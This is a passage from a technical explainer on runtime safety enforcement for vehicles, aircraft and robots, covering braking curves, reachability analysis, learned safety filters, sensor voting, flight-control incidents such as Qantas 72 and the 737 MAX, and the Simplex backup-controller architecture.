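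The distance is longer when the information about a train is less precise. For a three-coach train at 160 km/h, the agency calculates 2,107 metres if the computer holds braking data for that exact type of train. If staff enter a single percentage for the braking power instead, and a general formula converts it into a deceleration, the same train needs 2,464 metres.

The agency warns against confusing the reliability of the computer with that of the brakes. The equipment on the train is allowed to fail to command the brakes at most once in a billion hours, but this limit does not cover brakes that respond badly to the command. UIC's *Emergency Brake Valves Performance on ERTMS Lines*, a project description from the international railway union, raised this problem. The requirements for emergency brake valves did not guarantee the response time that ETCS assumes, so trains might need longer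 to stop than calculated. At 300 km/h, each second of delay adds 83 metres to the stopping distance.

The method has changed little since. The European Railway Agency's *ERA Braking curves tool handbook* (2024) applies the newer version 4.0.0 of the specification and still calculates the emergency curve and the intervention limit. EN 17997, a standard for deriving the braking data of fixed-composition trains, followed in 2025, according to iTeh's *Railway applications* (2025).

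### Safe following distances for cars

A train stops before a fixed point, but a car usually follows another car that is also moving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules for this situation called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. For two cars in the same lane, the minimum distance is

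d_min = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b_min − v_f² / 2b_max

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car travels at speed vᵣ and the front car at v_f. The formula assumes that the front car may brake at any moment, but no harder than b_max. During its response time ρ the rear car may even accelerate, at up to a, and afterwards it brakes at b_min or harder. If the front car is standing still, the rear car does not accelerate, ρ is 0.2 seconds and b_min is 5, the formula gives the 4.8 metres of the earlier example.

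In this example, two cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it brakes and 55.1 metres while braking, and the front car needs 25 metres to stop. The minimum distance is therefore 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving at that speed.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that cars that follow the model in one lane do not collide. The proof holds for any numbers that satisfy its assumptions, but the designer still has to choose them. Suppose the designer sets b_max to 6 because drivers rarely brake harder than that. The minimum distance falls to 32 metres. If the front car then brakes at 8 and the rear car does only what the formula requires, the rear car is still moving at about 8 metres per second when they collide. A higher b_max avoids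 this but requires a longer gap, which other drivers will move into in dense traffic.

The guarantee also depends on other drivers. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) says the rules would lead to zero accidents if all cars followed them. A car that obeys RSS can still be hit from behind by a driver who does not. The rules are meant to permit assertive driving and forbid aggressive driving, a distinction that *Algorithmic Ethics* describes as social because it depends on what a society accepts. The value of b_max also depends on what a society accepts, so physics alone cannot settle it.

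Finally, the formula takes the speeds and the distance as known. If a sensor overestimates the front car's speed by 1 metre per second in the example above, the calculated gap is 2.6 metres too short. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, cites later work that allows for such errors and a study that calibrated the parameters with recordings of human driving. These refinements make the assumptions more realistic, but a driver can still do something the recordings did not contain.

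### Reachability as a game against the worst disturbance

A formula gives the safe states for braking in a straight line, but most systems have no such formula. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a general method for computing the largest safe set. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains it as a game between a controller, which acts to keep the system within its limits, and a disturbance, which acts to push it out. For example, if two aircraft must stay five miles apart, one is the controller and the other is the disturbance.

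The analysis gives the disturbance an advantage by letting it depend, at each instant, on the action the controller has just chosen. Wind does not respond to a drone's commands, but a guarantee has to cover every wind the model allows, including the one that happens to be worst for whatever the drone does.

Let ℓ(x) be the margin in state x, for example the distance to the obstacle. The value V(x) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it starts in x and the controller and the disturbance both make their best moves. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) explains that if V(x) is positive, the controller can always keep some distance from the forbidden states, and if it is negative, the disturbance can force a violation whatever the controller does.

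For the vehicle without a disturbance, V = d − v²/10. When d is 8 metres and v is 6 metres per second, the vehicle can stop with V = 4.4 metres to spare. If a disturbance can reduce braking by up to 2 metres per second squared, the worst case leaves 3, and V falls to 8 − 36/6 = 2 metres. If it could reduce braking by 4, the vehicle would need 18 metres to stop but have only 8. Allowing for larger disturbances strengthens the guarantee but can leave hardly any safe states.

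In general, V has to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, which for an unlimited period reads

0 = min{ ℓ(x) − V(x), max_u min_d ∇V(x) · f(x, u, d) }

Here u is the control action, d the disturbance, f the rate at which the state changes and ∇V the slope of V. The equation covers two cases. If the worst moment is now, V equals the present margin, and if it is still to come, V stays constant as long as u and d are both chosen optimally. The enforcer can also use the slope to determine which action to take at the boundary.

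A computer solves the equation on a grid of states. It starts with V = ℓ everywhere and works backwards in time. At each grid point it finds the best action against the worst disturbance and lowers V if even that action leads to a smaller margin. It repeats this until the values stop changing. The states where V is not negative form the largest safe set, apart from numerical errors.

Wabersich and colleagues did this for a pendulum that a motor holds upright. The pendulum may lean by up to 0.3 radians (17 degrees), but at that angle gravity exerts a torque of 5.9 newton metres and the motor can supply only 3. The motor can hold the pendulum still only up to about 0.15 radians. From many states within the limit, it therefore cannot stop the pendulum from exceeding the limit, unless the pendulum is already swinging back. The calculation used a grid of 101 × 201 points and took roughly a minute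 on an ordinary laptop. The team kept only states with V of at least 0.02, to allow for errors in the calculation. The resulting safe set was much larger than one based on a simple stabilising controller, and the enforcer intervened less often.

Each new state variable multiplies the size of the grid. With 100 points per variable and the same speed per point, a problem with three variables would take about 50 minutes, one with five almost a year, and one with six 94 years. A computer 100 times faster could handle only one more variable in the same time. Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, put the practical limit at about five variables.

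Some systems can be split into parts that need much smaller grids. If a ten-dimensional system separates into two parts with four variables each and one with two, the three grids have about 200 million points together, while a single grid would have 10²⁰. Bansal and colleagues describe exact results of this kind for a drone model with ten variables. If the parts influence each other too strongly, engineers can treat that influence as a disturbance, which preserves the guarantee but makes the safe set smaller than it needs to be.

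### Polynomials instead of grids

Sum-of-squares methods avoid the grid by looking for a formula for h. The engineer chooses a polynomial of fixed degree with unknown coefficients, and a computer searches for coefficients that satisfy the boundary condition. Certain polynomials must then be shown never to be negative, and writing each one as a sum of squares is enough to prove this. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² is never negative because it equals (x − y)² + y². Computers can search for such sums efficiently with convex optimisation, and the proof covers every state, including those between grid points.

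The result is a safe set but rarely the largest one, since a polynomial of low degree can only describe simple shapes. Raising the degree soon requires much more computation, especially with many variables. A polynomial of degree 8 has up to 45 terms with two variables and 203,490 with thirteen. If the search finds nothing, a safe set may still exist, and the engineer has to try a higher degree or a different form.

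Hess and colleagues add that the method usually needs a system whose equations are polynomials in which the control action enters linearly. The pendulum's equations are not polynomials, because gravity acts on it through the sine of its angle. An engineer could replace sin θ with θ − θ³/6, which is accurate to about 0.00002 at 0.3 radians, and treat the error as a disturbance. Friction, contact and tyre grip are harder to approximate. Engineers have nevertheless used sum-of-squares methods for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control.

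### Learned value functions

A neural network can store an approximate V without a grid. DeepReach trains a network on randomly chosen states, adjusting it until it nearly satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi equation there. Training begins at the end of the time horizon, where V equals ℓ, and gradually moves backwards. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) builds on DeepReach. Other methods use reinforcement learning. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) report accurate value functions for test problems with up to 80 dimensions, far more than any grid can handle.

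These methods give up the proof that the limit can be kept. Tabbara (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, notes that neither a learned value function nor the safe controller derived from it is guaranteed to be correct. If a network overestimates the vehicle's value by 1 metre, the enforcer brakes at 2.6 metres instead of 3.6, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at 3.2 metres per second. An underestimate of 1 metre only makes the enforcer brake early. *ConDR* (2026) therefore trains its network to err toward underestimates, which causes unnecessary interventions.

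Errors are also hardest to detect in high-dimensional problems, where learning is most useful. *ConDR* includes tests on aircraft problems with three and six dimensions, which have exact solutions, so the simulations could start from states known to be safe. No exact solution was available for its problems with nine and thirteen dimensions, so a collision could mean either that the network was wrong or that it was already unavoidable from the starting state.

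Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, correct the network while it runs. Their method, ACoFi, works as follows:

1. The network predicts the safety value Q of the action that the primary controller proposes.
2. One step later, a new camera image gives an updated estimate R of the same value. If Q was higher than R, the difference is an overestimate, and the filter adds it to a list.
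3. From this list the filter chooses a margin q that is larger than most past overestimates.
4. The primary controller may act only if its next Q exceeds the safety threshold by at least q. Otherwise a learned safe controller takes over.

The share of past overestimates that may exceed q is αₜ, and it changes after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target error rate, λ sets the speed of adjustment, and errₜ is 1 if the latest overestimate was larger than q and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each error lowers αₜ by 0.04, which makes the filter more cautious, and each step without an error raises αₜ by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in five is an error. If αₜ starts at 0.2, the error rate is guaranteed to be at most 37% over the first 100 steps and at most 21.7% over the first 1,000.

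Huriot and colleagues rightly call this a soft guarantee. It limits an average over time, like the cost budgets used in training, so a single permitted error could still cause serious harm. It also applies to the network's estimates of safety, not to actual collisions.

The experiments have the same weakness, because they count a step as unsafe when the learned value function rates it unsafe. In a simulated car task of 1,000 steps, the primary controller alone had 287 unsafe steps per run on average. A filter with a fixed threshold reduced this to 140, and ACoFi with a target error rate of 0.1 to 20. The filters also reduced how often the car reached its goal, from 5.9 times per run without a filter to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with ACoFi.

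Adaptive correction is most useful when conditions differ from those in training and nobody can compute the true safe set. If part of the problem has an exact solution, such as a vehicle's stopping distance, a designer can enforce that part separately and leave the rest to the learned filter.

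## Sensors and computers on which the limit depends

An enforcer works with measured values, which can differ from the true state of the machine. If a sensor shows an obstacle 20 metres away when it is 3 metres away, the enforcer lets the vehicle drive on. A sensor that reports an obstacle on a clear motorway can also cause harm, because the enforcer may brake hard in front of the traffic behind. On a machine that can safely stand still, a false intervention mostly causes delay. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its enforcer intervenes by moving the controls, and a false reading can make it push the nose down when nothing is wrong.

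### Voting between sensors

Designers usually guard against a faulty sensor by measuring the same quantity with several sensors. If two sensors disagree, one of them is wrong, but the computer cannot determine which. With three, it can follow the majority.

The voting rule affects both missed dangers and false alarms. Suppose that each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a real danger and a 1% chance of signalling one that does not exist, and that the sensors fail independently:

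| Arrangement | Protection misses a real danger | Protection acts without need |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, either can trip | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three sensors, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Process plants often use three sensors because this arrangement performs well on both criteria and lets technicians test one sensor while the other two stay in service.

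For a quantity that varies continuously, such as the angle of attack (the angle at which the air meets the wing), the computer can take the median, or middle, reading. If three sensors read 2°, 2.2° and 50°, the mean is 18.1° but the median is 2.2°. As long as no more than one sensor is faulty, the median is either a healthy reading or a value between two healthy readings, so its error is no larger than that of a healthy sensor.

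A single cause can disable several sensors. If 5% of failures in the example affect all three at once, the chance of missing a real danger rises from 0.03% to about 0.08%. Adding more sensors of the same type would not help much, because they would share the same weakness.

In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A321 froze in the same position as the aircraft climbed away from Bilbao. Their matching readings overrode the healthy sensor's, and the aircraft's stall protection pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The U.S. Department of Transportation later published a rule requiring new software for the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control pitch and roll on this family of aircraft. The new version was better at detecting blocked sensors, including several at once.

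### Plausibility checks and error bounds

A computer can also check whether a reading is physically possible. The vehicle from the previous section approaches an obstacle at 6 metres per second, so if it measures the distance ten times a second, each reading should be 0.6 metres shorter than the last. A drop from 8 metres to 2 between readings would imply a speed of 60 metres per second, so the sensor may have failed. But a pedestrian stepping into the road can cause the same drop. A slow vehicle can brake first and check the next reading afterwards, because braking for a false reading does little harm. An aircraft often has no equally harmless response.

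A stronger check calculates the same quantity from different sensors. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) describes a backup airspeed that comes from the angle of attack, the aircraft's weight and the load factor, without using the normal airspeed probes. The physics behind it is the lift equation, which gives the speed as

V = √(2nW / (ρSC))

Here n is the load factor, W the weight, ρ the air density, S the wing area and C the lift coefficient, which depends mainly on the angle of attack. With W = 600,000 newtons, S = 120 square metres, n = 1, C = 0.6 and sea-level density, the speed is about 117 metres per second, or 227 knots. If the probes show 150 knots, something is wrong. Airbus reports that the function activates more than once a day across the fleet, so unreliable airspeed is not a rare fault. The backup still depends on the angle-of-attack sensors and would be wrong if they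 froze.

Healthy sensors also have small errors, and the designer can build these into the safe set. The vehicle could avoid the obstacle if d ≥ v²/10. If the measured distance may be wrong by up to 0.3 metres and the measured speed by up to 0.5 metres per second, the enforcer should require

d − 0.3 ≥ (v + 0.5)²/10

where d and v are now the measured values. At 6 metres per second, the last braking point moves from 3.6 to about 4.5 metres. This margin covers every error up to the stated size. A broken sensor can be wrong by any amount, so the guarantee also needs voting or plausibility checks to keep broken sensors out of the calculation.

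### Losing protection in stages

When the sensors disagree and the computer cannot tell which is right, the enforcer may have to give up some of its limits. It can keep those that depend on other sensors. Airbus's airliners do this through different sets of control rules, called laws:

| Law | Limits that remain | Example of a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Load factor, pitch, bank, angle of attack and speed | No serious failure |
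| Alternate | Load factor; the others weaken or disappear, depending on the failure | Two sources of air data have failed |
| Direct | None; the control surfaces follow the pilot's stick directly | All three inertial units have failed |

In normal law, the pilots cannot exceed the limits however far they move the stick, but in alternate law they can stall the aircraft. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and the computers went to alternate law. The pilot kept pulling the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

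Switching protection off at the first sign of doubt therefore gives up a safety benefit. Airbus credits envelope protection with helping to cut the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents by 90% compared with airliners without electronic flight controls. Those airliners are older designs that differ in many other ways, so protection probably accounts for only part of the reduction. A newer Airbus function keeps a limit on the pitch angle in alternate law, which delays a stall if the pilot keeps pulling back on the stick. Inertial sensors measure the pitch angle, so blocked airspeed probes do not affect it.

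### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its nose suddenly dropped. It had three sources of angle-of-attack data, and only one was faulty. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the dive to a weakness in the way the flight computers handled the faulty data:

1. One of the three units that supply air and motion data began to send short spikes of false values. Some showed an angle of attack of about 50°, when the true angle was about 2°.
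2. When a reading departed too far from the median, the flight computers ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. After 1.2 seconds, they went back to the current readings. If a second spike arrived at that moment, it passed through the check.
4. The false angle triggered the stall protection, and the computers moved the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that control pitch, to push the nose down.

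The aircraft pitched down to 8.4° below the horizon and lost 650 feet. A second, smaller dive followed a few minutes later. People not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling, and 119 of those on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

The check worked for a single spike, and the computers would have rejected the unit if the error had lasted a long time. The designers had not allowed for two short spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Aircraft of this type and the related A340 had flown more than 28 million hours without another known case, so ordinary flight testing had almost no chance of finding the flaw. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article from Belgium's centre for solar data, notes that Airbus later redesigned how the computers process the angle of attack.

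### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

The Boeing 737 MAX has engines that are larger and sit further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. Boeing added a function called MCAS to compensate. When the measured angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

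On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor of Lion Air flight 610 was reading about 21° too high. The flight-control software MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the pilots repeatedly countered it before they lost control. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to about 75° shortly after take-off, while the right one showed about 15°. MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

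A comparison of the two sensors would have revealed the fault in both cases. The hazard analysis was also wrong. In its early safety assessment, Boeing assumed that MCAS could move the stabiliser by 0.6° at a time, but the final version could move it by 2.5°. MCAS could also start again five seconds after the pilots stopped correcting it, so the effect could build up. Boeing expected pilots to recognise and correct a false activation within seconds, but the same faulty sensor also set off stall and airspeed warnings, which made the problem harder to recognise.

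The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and switches itself off if they differ by more than 5.5°, because two sensors are not enough to determine which reading is right. Boeing could accept this because pilots can fly the aircraft safely without MCAS. The system activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column.

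### JetBlue flight 1230

On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) records, gives the official account. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and diverted to Tampa. Of the 124 people on board, 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. A sudden change in pitch can throw people about the cabin even if the aircraft barely descends.

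The evidence points to one of the two ELACs. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators, says the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and probably happened as control switched from one ELAC to the other. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes JetBlue's report to the US aviation regulator, which named ELAC 2 as the cause based on flight recorder data. The autopilot stayed on throughout.

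In its preliminary report of 29 January 2026, the NTSB wrote that Airbus had identified the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor. The investigation was still open in May 2026, and the NTSB had not determined a cause.

Airbus developed software version L104 to reduce loss of control in flight by keeping protection available after failures, according to its *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024). L104 introduced the pitch limit in alternate law and kept the envelope protections working after certain double failures.

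On 28 November 2025, Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* told airlines to return to the previous software version, L103+, before the next flight. Airbus warned that, in the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Regulators made the change mandatory. Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, of which fewer than 100 still needed the change when the article appeared. Aircraft that returned to L103+ lost the improvements made in L104.

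#### Airbus's explanation

Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data that the flight controls need. A high-energy particle can strike a memory chip and flip a bit, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. For example, a computer might store an angle of 5° as 00000101. If a particle flips the second bit from the left, which is worth 64, the stored angle becomes 69°. The chip is not damaged and works normally afterwards.

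Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, describes the usual defences. Several computers perform the same calculation and vote on the result, and error-correcting memory repairs many flipped bits. Software can add further protection. On the Airbus A380 landing gear, which Daniels worked on, the program kept three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted. If one copy changed, the program restored it from the others. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other computer channels did not cross-check and that lacked enough protection in software, but calls this a guess.

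According to SIDC, Airbus engineers reached their explanation by trying many scenarios on a simulator connected to real flight computers and hydraulic parts, and ruling out everything except a bit flip caused by radiation. This is reasonable evidence that L104 had a weakness, but weaker evidence about what happened on flight 1230, because elimination can identify the true cause only if it was among the scenarios tested.

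#### Doubts about the sun

The sun was quiet that day. SIDC reports no burst of solar protons and considers a cosmic ray the more likely cause. Cosmic rays reach the Earth whatever the sun is doing. Airbus could therefore be right about the weakness in L104 and wrong to connect the event with intense solar radiation.

Visual Approach (2025), an aviation analysis firm, also found unusually low proton levels on 30 October. It adds that a strong solar storm on 11–13 November led to no known upsets, although the aircraft still had L104. The lack of upsets during the storm is weaker evidence than it looks. SIDC says radiation at cruising altitude rose to nearly ten times its normal level, but ten hours at ten times the normal rate would equal only about four days of ordinary exposure. If the fault is rare enough to have appeared once in months of flying, we should expect no upsets from four days'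 worth of exposure.

Three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which makes the ELAC. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that their lawyers argue the French notice mentions a switch between computers but not radiation. The two explanations are compatible, since radiation could flip a bit and cause a fault that leads to the switch.

The regulators' documents do not settle the question. *Notification of a Proposal to issue an Airworthiness Directive* (2026), from the European aviation regulator EASA, calls an ELAC malfunction a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. The proposal would also let airlines install later ELAC versions instead of L103+. EASA's *Flight Controls* (2026), the directive that followed, took effect on 22 July 2026 and replaced the emergency order.

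### When a neural network detects the hazard

In all these cases, the computers had a wrong number for something they were measuring. A neural network that finds obstacles in camera images can also miss an obstacle entirely. The enforcer calculates a braking distance only for obstacles the network reports, so if the network misses a pedestrian, the enforcer has no constraint to apply for that pedestrian. In the condition d ≥ v²/10, d becomes the distance to the next object the network detected, perhaps 100 metres further on, and the vehicle keeps driving. A half-metre margin can compensate for a network that places the pedestrian half a metre too far away, but not for one that fails to detect the pedestrian, and neither can a larger margin.

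Copies of a network share its blind spots, so a second source of information should work differently from the first. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, treat neural networks as untrustworthy from the start. They tested their design on a small rover with a camera and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The safety functions run in a separate part of the computer and can limit the rover's speed and how close it gets to obstacles. Safety functions like these can brake for anything solid within the stopping distance without recognising what it is, but they may also brake for spray or a drifting plastic bag.

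Another approach is to monitor the images themselves. The monitor scores how unfamiliar each image looks compared with the training data, and raises an alarm above a chosen threshold. The simplest score is the network's own confidence, with low confidence counting as unfamiliar. Liang, Li and Srikant (2018) tested this on a network trained to recognise ten kinds of object in small photographs. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, the monitor also accepted 34.7% of images from an unfamiliar collection. An improved score called ODIN reduced this to 4.3%.

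Error rates depend heavily on how much the unfamiliar images differ from the familiar ones. In OpenOOD v1.5 (2023), a larger benchmark, the confidence score ranked a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random familiar one about 85% of the time when the two collections were very different. This fell to about 76% when they were similar, while guessing would give 50%. Newer methods do better, but they still have more trouble with similar images.

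A monitor that does well on such a test can still be impractical on the road. If it wrongly rejects 5% of familiar images, at ten images a second, it raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. To allow only one false alarm an hour, it could reject no more than one familiar image in 36,000, and a threshold that lenient would accept many more unfamiliar ones. The designer could require five alarms in a row before the system responds, but this takes about half a second, in which the vehicle travels another 3 metres.

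A monitor that flags unfamiliar images can also miss dangerous errors, because a network sometimes overlooks a pedestrian in an ordinary scene. Nesti and colleagues mention such monitors, estimates of the network's uncertainty and defences against manipulated images as possible additions to their design, but leave them for future work. Until monitors are more accurate, a mild response, such as slowing down, makes their false alarms easier to tolerate. Slowing from 6 to 3 metres per second cuts the vehicle's braking distance from 3.6 metres to 0.9.

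## Switching to a verified backup controller

The simplest enforcer passes on the primary controller's command as long as that command is safe, and otherwise hands control to a backup controller. Lui Sha, Bruce Krogh and Danbing Seto of Carnegie Mellon University began developing this design, called the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s, according to the slides for *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*. Simplex is the best-known form of run-time assurance, in which verified monitors and backups limit what an unverified function can do while it operates.

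Engineers use a verified backup controller because they cannot yet completely verify a realistic learned controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as letting the learned controller act only while the conditions that make its behaviour safe hold.

### How the switch works

A Simplex system repeats the following cycle many times a second:

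1. The primary controller reads the state and proposes a command.
2. The backup controller computes its own command from the same state, so that it is ready at any moment.
3. The monitor predicts the state after one more step under the primary controller's command, and checks whether the backup could still keep the limits from there.
4. The decision logic sends the primary controller's command to the actuators if the check succeeds, and the backup's command if it fails.
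5. While the backup is in control, the decision logic checks whether the system has met the condition for returning control.

For the vehicle approaching an obstacle at 6 metres per second, the backup controller applies full braking. The vehicle starts 8 metres from the obstacle and must start braking by 3.6 metres from it to stop in time, so the backup controller does not intervene for the first 4.4 metres. It then applies the brakes fully, and the vehicle stops 1.2 seconds later, just as it reaches the obstacle.

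The monitor has to predict the vehicle's next position because a real computer checks only at intervals. With ten checks a second, the vehicle is 3.8 metres from the obstacle at one check and 3.2 metres from it at the next. If the monitor tested only the present state, it would detect no problem at 3.8 metres, start braking at 3.2, and let the vehicle hit the obstacle at 2 metres per second. If it predicts the next position, it brakes at 3.8 metres and the vehicle stops 20 centimetres short.

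In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe two ways to carry out this check. An explicit monitor uses a safe set that engineers computed in advance, here d ≥ v²/10. An implicit monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state and tests whether the vehicle comes to rest in time. Simulation suits systems whose safe set is too complex to compute, and it is easy to adapt. On a wet road, for example, only the deceleration value has to change. But the computer has to finish the simulation before the next command is due, and the prediction becomes less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

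Even the backup controller can be unverified if the monitor uses simulation to check the paths it proposes. Each time the monitor finds a safe path to a standstill, it stores the path. If the backup later fails to produce a new safe path, the vehicle follows the stored one. Engineers have to verify the simulation and the final state, but not the method that proposed the path.

### Setting the trigger early enough

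Switching works only if the monitor detects the problem early enough and the backup is trustworthy, according to NASA's Slagel, White and colleagues in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (2024). *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which applies the architecture to mobile phone networks, describes a common way to fail the first condition, which is to assume that the backup can recover from every state within the limits.

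Suppose a deviation grows by 10% at each step and must not exceed 50, and the backup controller can reduce it by at most 3 per step. At 30, the growth and the correction cancel out, so the backup can only bring the deviation down from values below 30. Above 30, the deviation will eventually exceed 50 even if the backup applies its full correction. The primary controller may also add 1 to the deviation in a single step, so a value of 26.4 could become 30 before the next check. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup at about 26.

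A stronger backup can recover from higher values. If it could reduce the deviation by 5 per step, it could hold any value up to and including the limit. For this reason, *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* requires the backup to have more authority over the actuators than the controller it replaces. That requirement suits a system in which deviations grow by themselves, but the vehicle does not need it because its speed rises only when someone accelerates.

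### Chattering and the return of control

The vehicle's enforcer uses a model in which the brakes slow it at 5 metres per second squared. On a good dry road, the actual rate might be 7. After two tenths of a second of full braking, the vehicle then has more room than the model predicted, and the check succeeds again. If the enforcer returns control at once and the primary controller holds its speed, the vehicle uses up the extra room by the next check, and the brakes come back on. In this example, the brakes go on six times in a second and a half before the vehicle stops.

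Engineers call such rapid switching chattering. The limit still holds, but chattering wears out actuators and makes the ride unpleasant. It can also excite vibrations that neither controller would cause alone.

A latched enforcer avoids the problem by leaving the backup in control until a separate release condition is met. The condition can be a fixed time, a particular state such as standstill, or a human operator's decision. In the example, a latched enforcer brakes once, and the vehicle stops 1.2 metres from the obstacle. Other designs require a minimum time under the backup, such as one second, or use hysteresis, which sets a stricter threshold for returning control than for taking it away. For example, the enforcer might take over when the spare distance reaches zero but return control only when that distance exceeds one metre.

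These measures must delay only the return to the primary controller, because a minimum dwell time for the primary would sometimes prevent the enforcer from switching to the backup when it had to.

Returning control to the primary controller also needs its own safety argument, because a state that is safe under the backup may not be safe under the primary. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) tests a quadrotor drone that flies past an obstacle of uncertain size. The drone follows a fast plan until it makes a single certified switch to a recovery mode, which stays on for the rest of the flight. The drone succeeded in all 20 trials. Switching back to the fast plan would require another certified condition.

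Frequent returns to the primary controller cause less trouble if the enforcer rarely intervenes. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) uses several backup controllers, each able to recover from a different set of states. Together they cover more states than any one of them, so the primary controller can keep control for longer. In tests with a limit of 1 metre on sideways deviation, the enforcer intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. The design uses hysteresis, but the safe region may be large enough to prevent chattering without it.

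### Giving the primary controller time to recover

Latching can also take control away from a primary controller that was about to solve the problem. Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, built a learned spacecraft controller that adapts to actuator faults, such as an actuator pushing in the opposite direction to its command. In simulation, it recovered from 97.8% of these reversals, while a conventional controller that did not allow for faults recovered from none. But the learned controller has to observe the fault before it can adapt, and meanwhile the spacecraft moves the wrong way. A latching enforcer responds to that movement by switching to a safe hold, so the learned controller cannot complete its recovery.

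Shojaei's solution is to let the controller adapt until a certified deadline, when the enforcer takes over if the controller has not recovered. The deadline comes from split conformal prediction, a statistical method. In a simple version, the engineer records how long the controller took in 99 earlier recoveries, sorts the times from shortest to longest and uses the 95th as the deadline. If the next recovery resembles the earlier ones, the probability that it takes longer than this is at most 5%. With the deadline, the controller remained 94.5% autonomous, and the enforcer still caught the cases in which the controller did not recover.

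This certificate limits how often the enforcer interrupts a recovery that would have succeeded, but it does not show that waiting is harmless. A spacecraft that points the wrong way for a minute may lose only some battery charge, but the vehicle 3.6 metres from its obstacle cannot wait. A designer can therefore allow time for recovery only where the backup could still keep the system within its limits at the deadline. The faults also have to resemble those in the earlier recoveries. When Shojaei tested faults outside the training range, the success rate fell to between 57% and 67%, even after retraining.

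*Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) instead requires the backup to bring the state back to the primary controller's region within a fixed time, without leaving a larger safe region on the way. This makes the length of each interruption predictable.

### The aviation standard for run-time assurance

ASTM International, a standards organisation, turned the architecture into requirements for drones in F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The standard calls the primary controller the "complex function" and divides the enforcer into parts:

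| Part | Task | Must meet the full assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Normally produces the output | No |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data before the other parts use them | Yes |
| Safety monitor | Detects misbehaviour and selects the source of the output | Yes |
| RTA switch | Passes on exactly one output at any time | Yes |
| Recovery function | Acts as the backup controller | Yes |

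A safety assessment of what could happen if the complex function failed determines the assurance level. If a failure could kill someone, the four other parts need the strictest development and testing, but the complex function itself can be a neural network or a commercial product whose source code only the manufacturer has seen. A human can be either the pilot whom the system monitors or the backup who takes over.

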